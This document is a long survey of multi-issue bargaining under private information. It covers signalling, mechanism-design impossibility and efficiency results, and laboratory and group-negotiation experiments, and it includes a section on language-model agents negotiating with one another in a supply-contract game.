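Sen (2000), in *Multidimensional Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, finds a similar distortion when a buyer privately knows how much each extra unit is worth. If a high-valuation buyer wants to hide this information, the low-valuation buyer purchases less than the efficient quantity. As the time between offers approaches zero, the loss from delay disappears but the distortion remains.

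Feng and colleagues find that once the buyer's forecasts are accurate enough, making them even more accurate benefits both firms. In earlier models where one firm makes a single offer, better forecasts mostly helped one firm at the other's expense.

### Language models in the same game

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had AI language models play this game against each other, with the costs, prices and demand figures above. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations. The main experiment covered 2,160 negotiations in which each model played both sides. It varied the buyer's demand, who made the first offer, and how patient the two sides were.

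The seller was equally likely to face either type of buyer. The two sides could exchange messages as well as formal offers, and got nothing if they failed to agree within ten rounds. The models' prompts included the payoff formulas and both discount factors, but no instructions on how to signal, screen or update beliefs.

In the benchmark equilibrium, a buyer who makes the first offer reveals his demand, and the seller accepts at once. If the seller makes the first offer, a high-demand buyer accepts it, while a low-demand buyer rejects it and makes an acceptable counter-offer in round two. Feng and colleagues derived their formal equilibrium for the case where the seller makes the first offer, so Liang and Xu worked out the case where the buyer does.

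| Main experiment | Models | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in agreement | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of the possible joint profit, before discounting | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share of the possible joint profit, after discounting | 66.2% | 96.4% |
| Buyer's share when the buyer is very impatient | 40.2% | about 13% |
| Buyer's share when the seller is very impatient | 70.9% | about 91% |

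The models usually found a good contract but took too long. The loss from this delay depends heavily on the discount factors in the prompts. A round between two models takes seconds, so Liang and Xu treat the discounted figure as a stress test, not an estimate of what a firm would lose. The models also divided the profit more evenly than the equilibrium does.

The most capable model from each company captured 98.9 per cent of the joint profit on average, compared with 91.0 per cent for the weakest, but took 3.25 rounds rather than 2.75. The weakest models also agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, although they were instructed to refuse such deals. The most capable models never did so in the main experiment. Most of the loss-making contracts came from two older models that don't reason step by step before answering.

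The models signalled, but not quite as the theory predicts. Buyers who made the first offer asked for 77.8 units on average when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, so their orders revealed which kind of demand they had. In theory, a buyer who needs to prove that demand is low should order less than the efficient 40 units, but the low-demand orders were slightly above that.

Liang and Xu also classified the reasoning behind each turn. On average, low-demand buyers tried to signal their type in 64.7 per cent of their turns, compared with 21.9 per cent for high-demand buyers. High-demand buyers tried to pass as low-demand buyers in 13.8 per cent of their turns, while low-demand buyers tried to mimic the other type in 1.3 per cent of theirs. So the models' reasoning partly reflected which buyers gain from honesty and which from bluffing.

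The models were less accurate about when to bluff. In the four patience settings of the main experiment, a high-demand buyer who makes the first offer has an incentive to imitate a low-demand buyer only when he is very impatient and the seller is patient. But the models bluffed this way least often when the buyer was very impatient.

Sellers were further from the equilibrium, in which they make a screening offer aimed at the high-demand buyer. Their opening offers averaged 60.5 units, about halfway between the two efficient quantities. A contract for 60 units reduces joint profit by about 366 with either type of buyer.

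The division also depended on which company made the model. When models played against copies of themselves, buyers received about 40 per cent of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. Liang and Xu attribute 90 per cent of the explained variation in the buyer's share to patience, but their calculation leaves out the company, and the four factors it includes explain only about 15 per cent of all the variation.

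Every offer in these experiments covered both quantity and payment, so the experiments tested signalling through the terms of a package, not through the choice of issues. Liang and Xu also told the models exactly how patient the other side was, which a real negotiator would rarely know.

### When priorities are private

In *The Game of Negotiations*, Bob's private value for the second item reflects his priorities in part, since it determines how much he cares about that item relative to the first. But because he pays in money, a higher value also gives him more to lose from delay. When he divides pies with Alice, only the ratio of his weights matters, and neither ratio makes him stronger on every issue.

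This removes the main reason to open with an offer on a single pie. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing two pies, they have the same known discount factor, and only Bob knows his weights on the pies. Once they have settled one pie and collected their shares, Bob's weight on the other cancels out as usual, so he can't get better terms on it by signaling his priorities with his first offer. For the same reason, a lukewarm Bob can't usefully start with the item of unknown value.

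The contents of a package can still signal private priorities. Suppose there are three rounds, δ is 1/2, and Bob makes the first offer. Alice's weights are (1, 2), as both know, and Bob's are either (5, 1) or (1, 2). If Alice is sure that Bob's are (5, 1), she can expect 1.2 from refusing, because in round two she could satisfy him with part of the first pie, which she values less than the second. If she is sure that they are (1, 2), she can expect only 0.75. If Bob's weights are (5, 1), he would therefore like Alice to think they are (1, 2).

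| Bob's package | Worth to Alice | Worth to a (5, 1) Bob | Worth to a (1, 2) Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives Alice 60% of the second pie | 1.20 | 5.40 | 1.80 |
| Gives Alice 37.5% of the second pie | 0.75 | 5.625 | 2.25 |
| Gives Alice 5% of the first pie and 35% of the second | 0.75 | 5.40 | 2.25 |

The first package is the best that a (5, 1) Bob can do if Alice recognises him. If the (1, 2) Bob offered the second package, the (5, 1) Bob would copy it. The (1, 2) Bob can instead offer the third package, which includes a small piece of the first pie, and then the (5, 1) Bob no longer gains by copying him. The (1, 2) Bob loses nothing by switching, but only because he has the same priorities as Alice. A Bob with other weights might have to give up something to prove them.

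Sometimes neither type wants to pass as the other. In the earlier three-round example, where Alice values both pies at 1 and Bob values one at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, suppose Bob makes the first offer instead. He keeps his favourite pie and gives her 72 per cent of the other. This offer is worth 0.93 to him, while a Bob with the opposite preferences would get only 0.35 by copying it. Sen similarly distinguishes cases where a high-valuation buyer reveals information to create value from cases where the buyer hides it to capture value.

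With three or more pies, opening with an offer on just one could still be useful as a signal of Bob's priorities, because those priorities affect what he and Alice can trade among the rest. Bac and Raff's model and the signalling models of Busch and Horstmann all have two issues, so they don't show whether Bob would do better to signal this way or to offer everything in one package.

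## What no bargaining procedure can overcome

So far, Alice's loss from not knowing Bob's preferences has depended on the rules. In the three-round example, she lost 0.4 if she could offer only one package and nothing if she could offer a menu. But when both possible types of Bob preferred the same pie, even her best menu left her with less than she would get if she knew his weights. To find out whether some other procedure could recover the difference, we would have to check every procedure, including those nobody has thought of.

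Mechanism design, a branch of economic theory, makes this possible with an imaginary broker. Each party privately reports its type to the broker, who carries out a deal by a rule both parties know. Such a rule can reproduce the outcome of any equilibrium of any bargaining game. The broker asks Alice and Bob for their types, works out what each would have done in the game, and gives them the result. Alice can't gain by lying to the broker, because if she could, she could also have gained by playing the game differently, and the original play wouldn't have been an equilibrium. This argument is called the revelation principle, and it means we need to study only rules that make honesty a best reply, which are called incentive compatible. Usually, every type must also expect at least as much from taking part as from staying out, and no outsider may subsidise the deal.

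### One item with two private values

The best-known result of this kind concerns a sale in which each side's reservation value is private. Suppose Alice can sell Bob one item. Only she knows the lowest price she would accept, and only he knows the highest price he would pay. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, prove that if these two prices are independent, and each can fall anywhere in its own range, and the ranges overlap, then no procedure that meets all three conditions can guarantee a sale whenever Bob's price is higher than Alice's.

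Suppose Alice's cost and Bob's value are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The broker could get both parties to report honestly by charging Bob the cost Alice reports and paying Alice the value Bob reports. Each party's report would then affect whether they trade but not the price that party faces, so neither could gain by lying. But if Alice's cost is 0.4 and Bob's value is 0.7, Bob pays 0.4, Alice receives 0.7, and the broker must cover the difference of 0.3. On average the broker loses 1/6, which equals the expected gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that every efficient scheme requires a subsidy at least this large.

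Without a subsidy, the best procedure leads to a sale only if Bob's value exceeds Alice's cost by at least 1/4. A simple game achieves this. Alice and Bob each write down a price, and if his is at least as high as hers, they trade at the average of the two. In one equilibrium, Alice asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4 if her cost is *s*, and Bob offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12 if his value is *b*. If her cost is 0.4 and his value is 0.6, she asks for 0.517 and he offers 0.483, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 0.2.

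This lets us separate the loss due to the procedure from the loss due to private information:

| Procedure | Average joint gain | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Trade whenever there is a gain | 0.167 | 100% |
| Best procedure without a subsidy | 0.141 | 84% |
| Alice names a price, which Bob accepts or refuses | 0.125 | 75% |

If Alice names a price, they lose a quarter of the full gain. A better procedure could recover about nine percentage points of that, but no procedure could recover the other sixteen.

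The result depends on the parties being unsure whether they should trade. If the item always cost Alice less than 1 and were always worth more than 2 to Bob, they could trade at 1.5 every time. The result also depends on which costs and values are possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3. With a fixed price of 2, which either party may refuse, they make every worthwhile trade and no others.

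No fixed price does this for the rug that Alice values at 0 or 8 and Bob at 2 or 10, because Bob won't pay more than 2 if he values it at 2, and Alice won't take less than 8 if she values it at 8. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2004), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, give a procedure that comes close. The price is 5 if Alice values the rug at 0 and Bob values it at 10. It is 2 if both values are low and 8 if both are high, but in these two cases the sale goes ahead only five times in six. If it always went ahead, Alice would claim to value the rug at 8 when she values it at 0, because that would earn her 4 on average instead of 3.5. The procedure's average joint gain is 3.33 out of a possible 3.5, and no procedure without a subsidy does better.

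The theorem also assumes that an extra pound is worth the same to a party whether or not that party has the item. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2015) drops this assumption and finds that efficient trade is usually possible if the parties' private information doesn't affect their utility too strongly.

### Several pies and no money

When the parties divide pies, both know that they should reach a deal, so private information affects which deal they reach. Pratt and Zeckhauser study private priorities over several divisible goods, with no money. They set aside the fight over who gets more and look for the best plan that the parties could agree on before one of them learns its preferences. If the ideal division would give that party a reason to lie about its preferences, the best plan that keeps it honest usually leads to a division that both sides would like to change, for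 at least one set of preferences that the party might have.

An earlier example shows how this happens. Alice valued each pie at 1, and Bob's weights were (3, 1) with probability 0.9 and (2, 1) with probability 0.1. Her best menu let him choose between two thirds of the first pie and half of each pie, and he chose half of each when his weights were (2, 1).

That division is inefficient, because Bob could trade his half of the second pie for another quarter of the first, which would leave him just as well off and Alice 0.25 better off. But a (3, 1) Bob, who cares relatively less about the second pie, would also have taken three quarters of the first pie if Alice had offered it. By offering the halves instead, Alice gets 0.25 less one time in ten and 0.083 more nine times in ten.

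Pratt and Zeckhauser derive the same logic for any number of goods. The plan must account for both what the honest type gets from a division and how much that division would tempt another type to lie. Changing the mix of goods helps deter lying if the two types value the goods in different proportions. If one type values everything more but in the same proportions, the mix can stay efficient. When both parties have private information, the best plan will usually be inefficient for every combination of types.

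Such a plan works only if the parties can't renegotiate. Once Bob has chosen half of each pie, he and Alice would both accept the swap. A (3, 1) Bob who expects her to agree to it will also choose the halves and end up with three quarters of the first pie, worth 2.25 to him instead of 2. Alice may as well offer three quarters to begin with. Renegotiation makes the final division efficient, but it lowers Alice's average payoff from 1.30 to 1.25.

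It could help to have Bob pay Alice when his report gets him a better division, either in money or, as Pratt and Zeckhauser suggest, with an hour of dishwashing. But some types might then prefer not to take part. Pratt and Zeckhauser also mention in a footnote that if the situation recurred many times, a rule could limit a party to making the more profitable report only a certain percentage of the time.

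### Rationing claims across many decisions

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) turn this idea into a general theorem. They link many independent copies of the same decision and require each party's reported types to match their expected frequencies. As the number of decisions grows, the loss per decision due to private information approaches zero. The theorem covers both private priorities without money and private reservation values with money.

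Suppose each proposed change to Alice and Bob's shop is worth 2, 1, −1 or −2 to each of them, independently and with equal probability, and neither will pay the other for a favour. Ideally, the one who cares more would get their way when they disagree. But if there is only one change to decide, each would always claim to care a lot. If the rule has to treat both parties and both options alike, the best they can do is vote and toss a coin when they disagree.

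With two changes, the rule can require Alice and Bob each to mark exactly one as more important. If they disagree about a change and only one of them has marked it, that person decides. If both or neither marked it, they toss a coin. Suppose the first change is worth 2 to Alice and −1 to Bob, and the second is worth 1 to her and −2 to him. With separate votes, there is a one in four chance that they adopt only the second change, although both would rather adopt only the first. When they mark the changes, Alice marks the first and Bob marks the second, so they always adopt only the first.

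Honesty is a best reply because the number of marks is fixed. If Alice moved her mark to the change she cares less about, she would be more likely to get her way on that change but less likely to get it on the one that matters more to her. The rule can still go wrong when she cares equally about both changes and has to mark one at random. When one party cares more about a disputed change, the other has a 1/4 chance of getting their way, compared with 1/2 under a coin toss.

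With more changes, each party marks half of them. The same method works for rugs. Alice has to report that half the rugs are worth 0 to her and half are worth 8, and Bob has to report that half are worth 2 to him and half are worth 10. They trade at the midpoint between their reported values whenever Bob's is higher. The table shows the average results if each party is as honest as the rule allows and picks at random which values to misreport.

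| Decisions linked | Reports that have to be false | Joint gain per change in the shop | Joint gain per rug |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, best separate procedure | – | 0.750 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.813 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.828 | 2.75 |
| 10 | 12% | 0.844 | 3.01 |
| 100 | 4% | 0.865 | 3.34 |
| Limit as the number grows | 0% | 0.875 | 3.50 |

Linking two changes in the shop recovers half of what separate votes lose, but linking two rugs makes the outcome worse. Jackson and Sonnenschein state in their 2004 version that linking already helps with two items, and leave the calculation to the reader. The simple linking rule used here overtakes the best separate procedure only at about 90 rugs. False reports do more harm with the rugs than in the shop because, if two rugs are each worth 8 to Alice, she has to pretend that one is worth 0 and may have to sell it to Bob when he values it at 2.

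In that case, she would rather not take part. Jackson and Sonnenschein therefore let either party call off the whole deal after learning its terms. With two rugs, this raises the average gain to about 2.72 per rug, still well below 3.33. As the number of rugs grows, the parties almost never use this right, because a run of bad luck across all the rugs becomes very unlikely.

With only two or three issues, results fall well short of the limit because a party's actual priorities often differ from the expected proportions. The share of false reports in the table is roughly 0.4 divided by the square root of the number of decisions, so halving it takes four times as many decisions. Jackson and Sonnenschein give the same square-root rate as a general bound on the loss, and note that the loss shrinks faster in many problems. *A note on linked bargaining* describes a refined rule for buyers and sellers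 under which the loss shrinks exponentially. Without money there is less room for improvement. In *Quota Mechanisms*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2023) derive a bound on the errors that such rationing can cause with any finite number of decisions, and prove that no other rule without payments can guarantee a lower one.

Most negotiations also lack the many similar decisions that the theorem requires. A recruit's salary, start date and non-compete clause aren't three draws from the same distribution, and nobody knows how often to expect a recruit to care a lot about each. Being short of money may also change how much the recruit cares about several of them at once. The theorem fits better when the same two parties deal with each other repeatedly. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that it still holds when decisions are made in sequence, provided the parties are patient enough.

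*Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects the 2007 paper's definition of being as honest as the rule allows. The corrected definition permits more false reports, but their share still approaches zero as the number of decisions grows, so the theorem still holds.

### Who owns the assets at the start

With only two assets, efficient trade may depend on who owns them and whether they are complements or substitutes. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) studies two parties who can pay each other. Each privately knows how much it values the first asset, the second asset and the pair. The assets are complements if the pair is worth more than the sum of their separate values, and substitutes if it is worth less. The table shows whether any procedure can meet the three conditions and always put the assets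 where they are worth most.

| | One party owns both | Each party owns one |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | Never | For some distributions of values |
| Substitutes | For some distributions of values | Never |

If one party owns two complements, splitting them is never efficient, so the parties are in effect trading a single item and face the same problem as in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem.

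When each party owns one of two complements, the extra value of the pair can fund payments that give both a reason to report honestly. Suppose Alice and Bob each own a patent. A single patent is worth at most 1 to either of them, and the pair is worth between 2 and 4. Each reports what the pair is worth to them. Whoever reports more gets both patents and pays the other's report minus 1, while the other receives 1. If Alice reports 3.5 and Bob 2.6, she pays 1.6 and he gets 1. Alice cannot gain by lying, because the price she pays if she wins depends only on Bob's report, and she prefers winning to receiving 1 exactly when the pair is worth more to her than he reports. The same holds for Bob. Neither does worse than by keeping a single patent. The winner always pays at least 1, so the scheme needs no subsidy, and the parties can adjust the payments to share any surplus, 0.6 in this example,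 without giving either a reason to lie.

With substitutes, this extra value disappears. A party that already owns one asset gains less from a second than the second would be worth on its own, yet the second asset's owner must be paid enough to sell even if they value it as highly as possible.

The possibility result for one party who owns two substitutes is narrower than it appears in the table, because it depends on cases where owning both assets can be worse than owning one, for instance because each patent carries a maintenance fee. The owner may then be glad to pass one on. Figueroa and Skreta note that the result would no longer hold if the owner could discard an unwanted asset for free.

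The pattern also changes if the two assets are identical, so that each party's private information is a single number. Efficient trade is never possible when one party owns both assets and the parties are unsure whether there is anything to gain from trade. When each party owns one, efficient trade is possible for some distributions of values, whether the assets are complements or substitutes.

### At least half of the gains

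These theorems show when some loss is unavoidable, but not how large it can be. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that when one item is traded for money and reservation values are private, the best procedure always secures at least half of the full expected gains from trade. For some distributions of values, it secures hardly more than half. The guarantee was previously known only to lie between 32 and 74 per cent. The lower figure came from a simple procedure in which one party, chosen at random, makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

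*Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* (Bergemann, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to many items, buyers and sellers. One party's values for different items may be related in any way, so a rich Bob may value every rug highly, but the parties' types must be independent. The guarantee also holds when the rules limit which trades can happen together.

Bergemann and colleagues prove their result without finding the best procedure, which can be extremely complicated with many items. They assign a penalty to breaking each of the conditions for honesty, participation and a balanced budget. Any suitable set of penalties gives an upper limit on what a procedure can achieve, and the lowest of these limits equals what the best procedure achieves. They show that every one of these limits is at least half of the full gains, so the best procedure achieves at least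 half.

The guarantee applies to the best procedure, but an ordinary package offer can do worse. When two items were worth 0.5 each to Alice, her single offer for the bundle secured 0.123 of a possible 0.25, slightly less than half, while separate offers secured three quarters of it.

Bergemann and colleagues also show that their theorem covers bilateral bargaining over any finite list of agreements, with private preferences on both sides. They treat each agreement as an item that Alice could sell to Bob, and allow at most one sale. If an agreement gives Alice utility *u*<sub>A</sub> and Bob *u*<sub>B</sub>, they set Bob's value for the item at *K* + *u*<sub>B</sub> and Alice's cost at *K* − *u*<sub>A</sub>, where *K* is a number large enough to keep both from being negative. The gain from the sale is then

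$$(K+u_B)-(K-u_A)=u_A+u_B$$

which is the joint gain from the agreement. Each agreement can be a whole package, so the result covers private priorities, and even issues that affect one another, like the licence and the maintenance contract. But it requires side payments in something that both parties value equally, so it doesn't cover Alice and Bob's shop.

For pies, the guarantee adds nothing, even when side payments are allowed. If a pie is worth *a* to Alice and *b* to Bob, cutting it in half gives them a combined value of (*a* + *b*)/2, which is at least half of what the pie is worth to whoever values it more. They can therefore get at least half of the full gains by cutting every pie in half, without making payments or learning anything about each other's priorities.

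## What people do in the laboratory

The results so far concern bargainers who calculate their best offer and expect the other side to do the same. In an experiment, people bargain for real money without working out an equilibrium, and the researcher can change the rules or the information while keeping everything else the same.

### Three items and no fixed turns

Bochet and colleagues ran their experiment with 930 participants at the University of Valencia. In each pair, a buyer and a seller could trade up to three items. For each item, a computer drew the buyer's value and the seller's cost at random from the whole numbers between 0 and 33. About half the items were worth trading, and a pair that traded exactly those would gain 17 points on average.

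The six main conditions had 510 participants. Both sides could make, accept or withdraw price offers at any time, but they couldn't talk or write to each other. After one minute, there was a 4 per cent chance every ten seconds that the computer would end the bargaining. A pair that continued for another minute therefore ran a 22 per cent risk of being cut off, in which case they kept the gains from items already traded but could not trade the rest. Each participant bargained ten times, with partners drawn at random from the same group of ten.

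In three of the six conditions, subjects could price only single items, and in the other three they could also price bundles. Each set of rules was tested with three levels of information: subjects knew only their own values or costs, they also knew the total gain available, or they knew everything about both sides.

Of the remaining participants, 240 played a version in which one side made take-it-or-leave-it offers, and 180 had only rough information about the other side's values.

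### When bundles helped

Bochet and colleagues measured how often subjects traded the items that were worth trading. They defined a small gain as 8 points or less, and for this measure they also reported results for gains above 15 points.

| What subjects knew | What they could price | Small gains | Gains above 15 | All gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own values | Both rules combined | 57% | 91% | 76% |
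| The total gain too | Single items | 54% | – | 72% |
| The total gain too | Any bundle | 72% | 85% | 79% |
| Everything | Both rules combined | 81% | 79% | 82% |

The cut-off of 8 comes from the theory of trade with private values. In the earlier example with values between 0 and 1, the best procedure without a subsidy led to a sale only if the gain was at least a quarter of the range. A quarter of 33 is 8.25, so in theory subjects who know only their own values should trade none of the items with small gains, but they traded 57 per cent of them. Presumably they exaggerated their costs, or understated their values, less than equilibrium bargainers would.

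Subjects who knew the total gain traded 72 per cent of these items when they could bundle and 54 per cent when they couldn't. This is the experiment's main evidence for bundling, fairly strong but not overwhelming. The comparison involves 17 groups of ten people. The probability of a difference this large arising by chance is 2.3 per cent on a simple test, and 2.8 or 5.6 per cent after two corrections for comparing several conditions.

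The freedom to bundle made a difference only in negotiations with at least two items worth trading. We would expect this from the known-surplus theorem of Jackson and colleagues, since a bundle helps only when the right deal includes more than one item.

When subjects knew only their own values, the freedom to bundle had no significant effect. This also fits the theory fairly well, since Alice's best menu in the earlier two-item examples earned her only 3 to 10 per cent more than separate offers if she didn't know the total. Bundling also had no significant effect when subjects knew everything, and for small gains the estimates slightly favour single prices. So the experiment supports bundling for people who know how much there is to gain but not which items it comes from, but it doesn't support the broader claim that bundles help whenever preferences are private.

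Learning the total gain could even hurt subjects who couldn't bundle. When several items were worth trading, their odds of trading an item with a very small gain were less than half those of subjects who knew only their own values and could bundle. The size of their demands may explain this, since they asked for an average of 58 per cent of the total gain in each single-item offer. If two items each yield a gain of 5 points, a seller who asks for 58 per cent of the total on one of them is asking for 5.8 points, which is more than that item's entire gain.

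Bundling also helped only when people could haggle. Bochet and colleagues found that it made no difference when one side made a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, although according to the theorem it should work just as well in that case.

### Why more information did not raise the joint gain

Subjects who knew everything traded more of the items with small gains than those who knew only their own values, but fewer of the items with large gains. These differences roughly cancelled out, since a pair loses as much by failing to trade one item with a gain of 20 as by failing to trade five items with a gain of 4 each. Pairs realised between 75 and 82 per cent of the possible joint gain in every condition, and the percentage did not differ significantly between levels of information.

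This is close to the theoretical maximum for subjects who knew only their own values. For a single item with evenly spread private values, the best procedure achieves 84 per cent of the full gain, and linking three items might raise that limit a little. Subjects who knew everything could have achieved 100 per cent, as could those who knew the total and could bundle items.

Bochet and colleagues attribute much of this shortfall to attitudes to risk and fairness. At the end of each session, subjects chose among six lotteries, ranging from an 80 per cent chance of €2 to a 30 per cent chance of €7. They also proposed how to split a sum of money with another person, who could refuse and leave both with nothing. About 64 per cent proposed an equal split, and 30 per cent proposed to keep more than half.

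When subjects knew everything, the odds that a series of offers would end in a trade were about 31 per cent lower if at least one of the two had proposed to keep more than half. Each step towards the riskier lotteries lowered the odds by another 24 per cent. The estimates were similar when subjects knew only the total, although the one for fairness was less certain. Neither fairness nor attitude to risk had a significant effect when subjects knew only their own values.

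The smallest share that subjects would accept in the splitting task didn't predict whether they reached a deal, perhaps because two people who both insist on half can agree. Bargaining was harder with people who wanted more than half and would risk a breakdown to get it. They took longer to agree and were less likely to make an offer halfway between the two sides' latest prices.

Information matters because people need it to work out what an equal split would be. In an example from Bochet and colleagues, a buyer values a bundle at 30 and it costs the seller 10. The buyer offers 12, the seller asks for 20, and they settle on 16. The buyer gains 14 and the seller only 6, but the price looks like a fair compromise to a seller who doesn't know the buyer's value.

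The evidence for this explanation is correlational, since Bochet and colleagues couldn't assign people an attitude to risk. Subjects also completed the two tasks after the bargaining, so the bargaining might have influenced their answers. But neither their experimental condition nor their earnings predicted how they answered.

In the 2021 draft of their paper, Bochet and colleagues describe a similar result from outside the laboratory. The economist Bradley Larsen studied wholesale used-car sales, in which bargaining sometimes follows an auction. The auction prices provide limits on what each side thinks a car is worth. Larsen found that private information should have reduced the gains from trade very little, yet the traders fell 12 to 23 per cent short of the full gain.

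### Starting small and meeting halfway

In theory, bargainers who know the total gain should trade all the items worth trading at once, as a bundle. Subjects usually made offers on single items first, starting with those that looked most promising, and turned to bundles later. When they could bundle, 32 to 42 per cent of the items they traded were part of a bundle.

This habit makes knowing the total gain less useful. Suppose a buyer and a seller know that the total gain is 20, and they trade one item on which the buyer gains 5. Neither knows how much the other gained, so neither knows how much is left to gain on the other two items, and the theorem no longer applies to those items.

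Subjects also demanded more for themselves when they offered bundles. The table shows the average share of the total gain they demanded when they were free to bundle.

| What subjects knew | Offers on one item | On two items | On three items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own values | 58% | 64% | 86% |
| The total gain too | 52% | 61% | 78% |
| Everything | 49% | 56% | 61% |

In theory, a bargainer who knows the total demands the same amount from every bundle, as Alice did with the rugs. If the demand grows with the bundle, the other side may prefer a smaller deal that leaves out a worthwhile item. In the experiment, accepted bundle offers didn't give the proposer a larger share than accepted single-item offers. Opening demands were higher for bundles, but the two sides bargained them down. The higher opening demands may be why bundles failed to help in the take-it-or-leave-it version, where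 the two sides couldn't bargain them down.

Subjects mostly took turns making offers, though they didn't have to. In a typical series of offers, three quarters of the offers after the first were replies to one from the other side. The most common concession was to move halfway from one's own last price to the other side's. Bochet and colleagues cite other studies that found the same habit on eBay and in talks over used cars, houses and trade tariffs. The odds of acceptance were about four times as high for offers that split the difference, even when the share of the gain was the same. But people who split the difference may also be keener to agree, so splitting it may not account for the whole effect.

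The experiment therefore gives mixed support to Rubinstein's model. People alternate offers without being told to, but they don't accept the first offer, even when they have complete information about each other.

### Telling people the total, or letting them work it out

Jackson and colleagues tested their own theorem in the laboratory, and their results also support it. They report that subjects can trade efficiently despite considerable private information if the rules for making offers are rich enough. Their experiments cover cases in which the two sides know the total gain, know it approximately or don't know it.

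Bochet and colleagues kept the number of items at three, banned messages, and compared levels of information with and without bundles. Jackson and colleagues mainly varied how many items the parties had to settle and whether they could communicate. Their subjects could work out the total from the way the researchers had drawn the values and costs, whereas Bochet and colleagues displayed it on the screen.

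Outside a laboratory, nobody tells bargainers the total gain, so they have to estimate it. An example from the lecture slides of Jackson and colleagues shows how inaccurate the estimate can be. There are twelve goods, each worth 0 or 40 to the seller and 10 or 50 to the buyer. If the values are equally likely and independent, the expected total gain is 210. With the values on the slide, it is 170. A seller who assumed 210 and demanded half of it would ask for 105, which is 62 per cent of the actual gain. The buyer would still make 65 from the right deal, but might well hold out for more.

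In both experiments, subjects trade items for money instead of dividing pies with private weights.

### Groups that take issues in turn

Psychologists and management researchers have studied trade-offs between issues more directly. In a typical exercise, each negotiator receives a private score sheet listing the points they would earn for each possible outcome on each issue. Each issue matters more to some negotiators than to others, so they can all do better by trading concessions. Some groups discuss the issues together and others settle them one by one, and the researchers compare the groups' total points.

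In *Negotiation in small groups*, Mannix, Thompson and Bazerman (1989) had groups of three negotiate over three issues, each with five possible outcomes. Some groups negotiated the issues as a package, while others had to take them in sequence. The groups also differed in whether they needed a unanimous decision or only a majority of two. Groups with a sequential agenda were less likely to reach mutually beneficial agreements. In an earlier version with the same title, Mannix, Thompson and Bazerman (1987) report that package groups also earned more points in total, and that the total did not depend on whether the members had equal power.

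But groups that took issues in sequence and decided by majority reached significantly poorer agreements than any of the other three kinds, including groups that took issues in sequence and decided unanimously. A majority of two can settle each issue without finding out what the third member cares about. Bargaining between Alice and Bob always requires both to agree, so the relevant comparison is between the two kinds of unanimous group. The majority groups' poor results may account for much of the overall difference between agendas.

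A year earlier, *Group negotiation* (Thompson, Mannix and Bazerman, 1988), by the same researchers, had found that groups with an explicit agenda did no worse in total points than groups with no agenda. Agenda groups that also decided by majority shared the points more unequally and formed more coalitions. The two experiments may have produced different results because the earlier one used groups with no agenda for comparison. Such groups are free to discuss all the issues at once but may still drift into settling them one at a time, as the subjects in Valencia did.

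Weingart, Bennett and Brett (1993), in *The Impact of Consideration of Issues and Motivational Orientation On Group Negotiation*, ran two experiments on groups of four. They varied whether groups considered the issues together or one at a time, and whether members had a cooperative or an individualistic attitude. In the first experiment, with a sample of 84, groups that considered the issues together were more likely to agree and reached better agreements. A cooperative attitude also improved the agreements.

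The second experiment examined how the groups reached their outcomes. Groups that considered the issues together exchanged more information and understood each other's priorities better. Cooperative groups could overcome the limits of taking issues in sequence because their members returned favours. If you give way on today's issue and trust me to give way on tomorrow's, we can trade across issues without putting both in one offer. In the models with separate pies, Bob never returns such favours.

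Patton and Balakrishnan (2012), in *Negotiating when outnumbered*, had people bargain face to face, with one salesperson facing a team of buyers. They negotiated several issues either simultaneously or in sequence. When they negotiated simultaneously, their agreements made better use of trade-offs, the seller earned more profit and the buyers were more satisfied. When they negotiated in sequence, the order of the issues affected the chance of reaching an agreement.

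This study comes closer than the group studies to testing the claim that the package is best for both sides, because it reports results for each side. But for buyers it measures satisfaction, and people can be satisfied with a deal that earns them less. Simultaneous talks are also not quite the same as package offers, because negotiators who discuss all the issues together may still settle some of them separately.

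Direct comparisons of package and issue-by-issue bargaining between two individuals are harder to find. *Toward a Theory of Agenda Setting in Negotiations* notes that research on two-party talks had mostly looked at single issues, or at several issues bargained simultaneously, which left little to compare. One early exception is a 1976 experiment by Yukl and colleagues. According to *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations* (Yao, Brett and colleagues, 2021), negotiators in that experiment who could make offers on only one issue at a time had more breakdowns or lower joint gains than those who could make only multi-issue offers.

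### The offers that negotiators choose

Most studies of pairs let people make whatever offers they like and count how often those offers combine issues. Yao and colleagues pooled 42 samples from 25 papers, covering 1,728 pairs. For each sample, they correlated the use of a type of offer with the pair's joint gain.

| Type of offer counted | Samples | Correlation with joint gain |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-issue | 24 | 0.31 |
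| Single-issue | 16 | −0.23 |
| Both, counted together | 18 | 0.03 |

A correlation of 0.31 means that the use of multi-issue offers accounts for about a tenth of the variation in joint gains. The correlation was similar in Western and non-Western samples, but it was 0.46 across four samples of executives and 0.09 across seven samples of MBA students, where it was not statistically significant.

Yao and colleagues describe two ways such offers could raise the joint gain. One is trial and error, in which a negotiator proposes packages that are equally good for her own side until the other side likes one. In the opening example, Alice values the two pies at 1 and 2, and Bob values them at 2 and 1. If Alice wants a payoff of 2, she could ask for the whole first pie and half of the second, which leaves Bob 0.5. If he refuses, she could ask for the whole second pie instead. That leaves him 2 and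 is the best trade, and she can find it without learning his weights.

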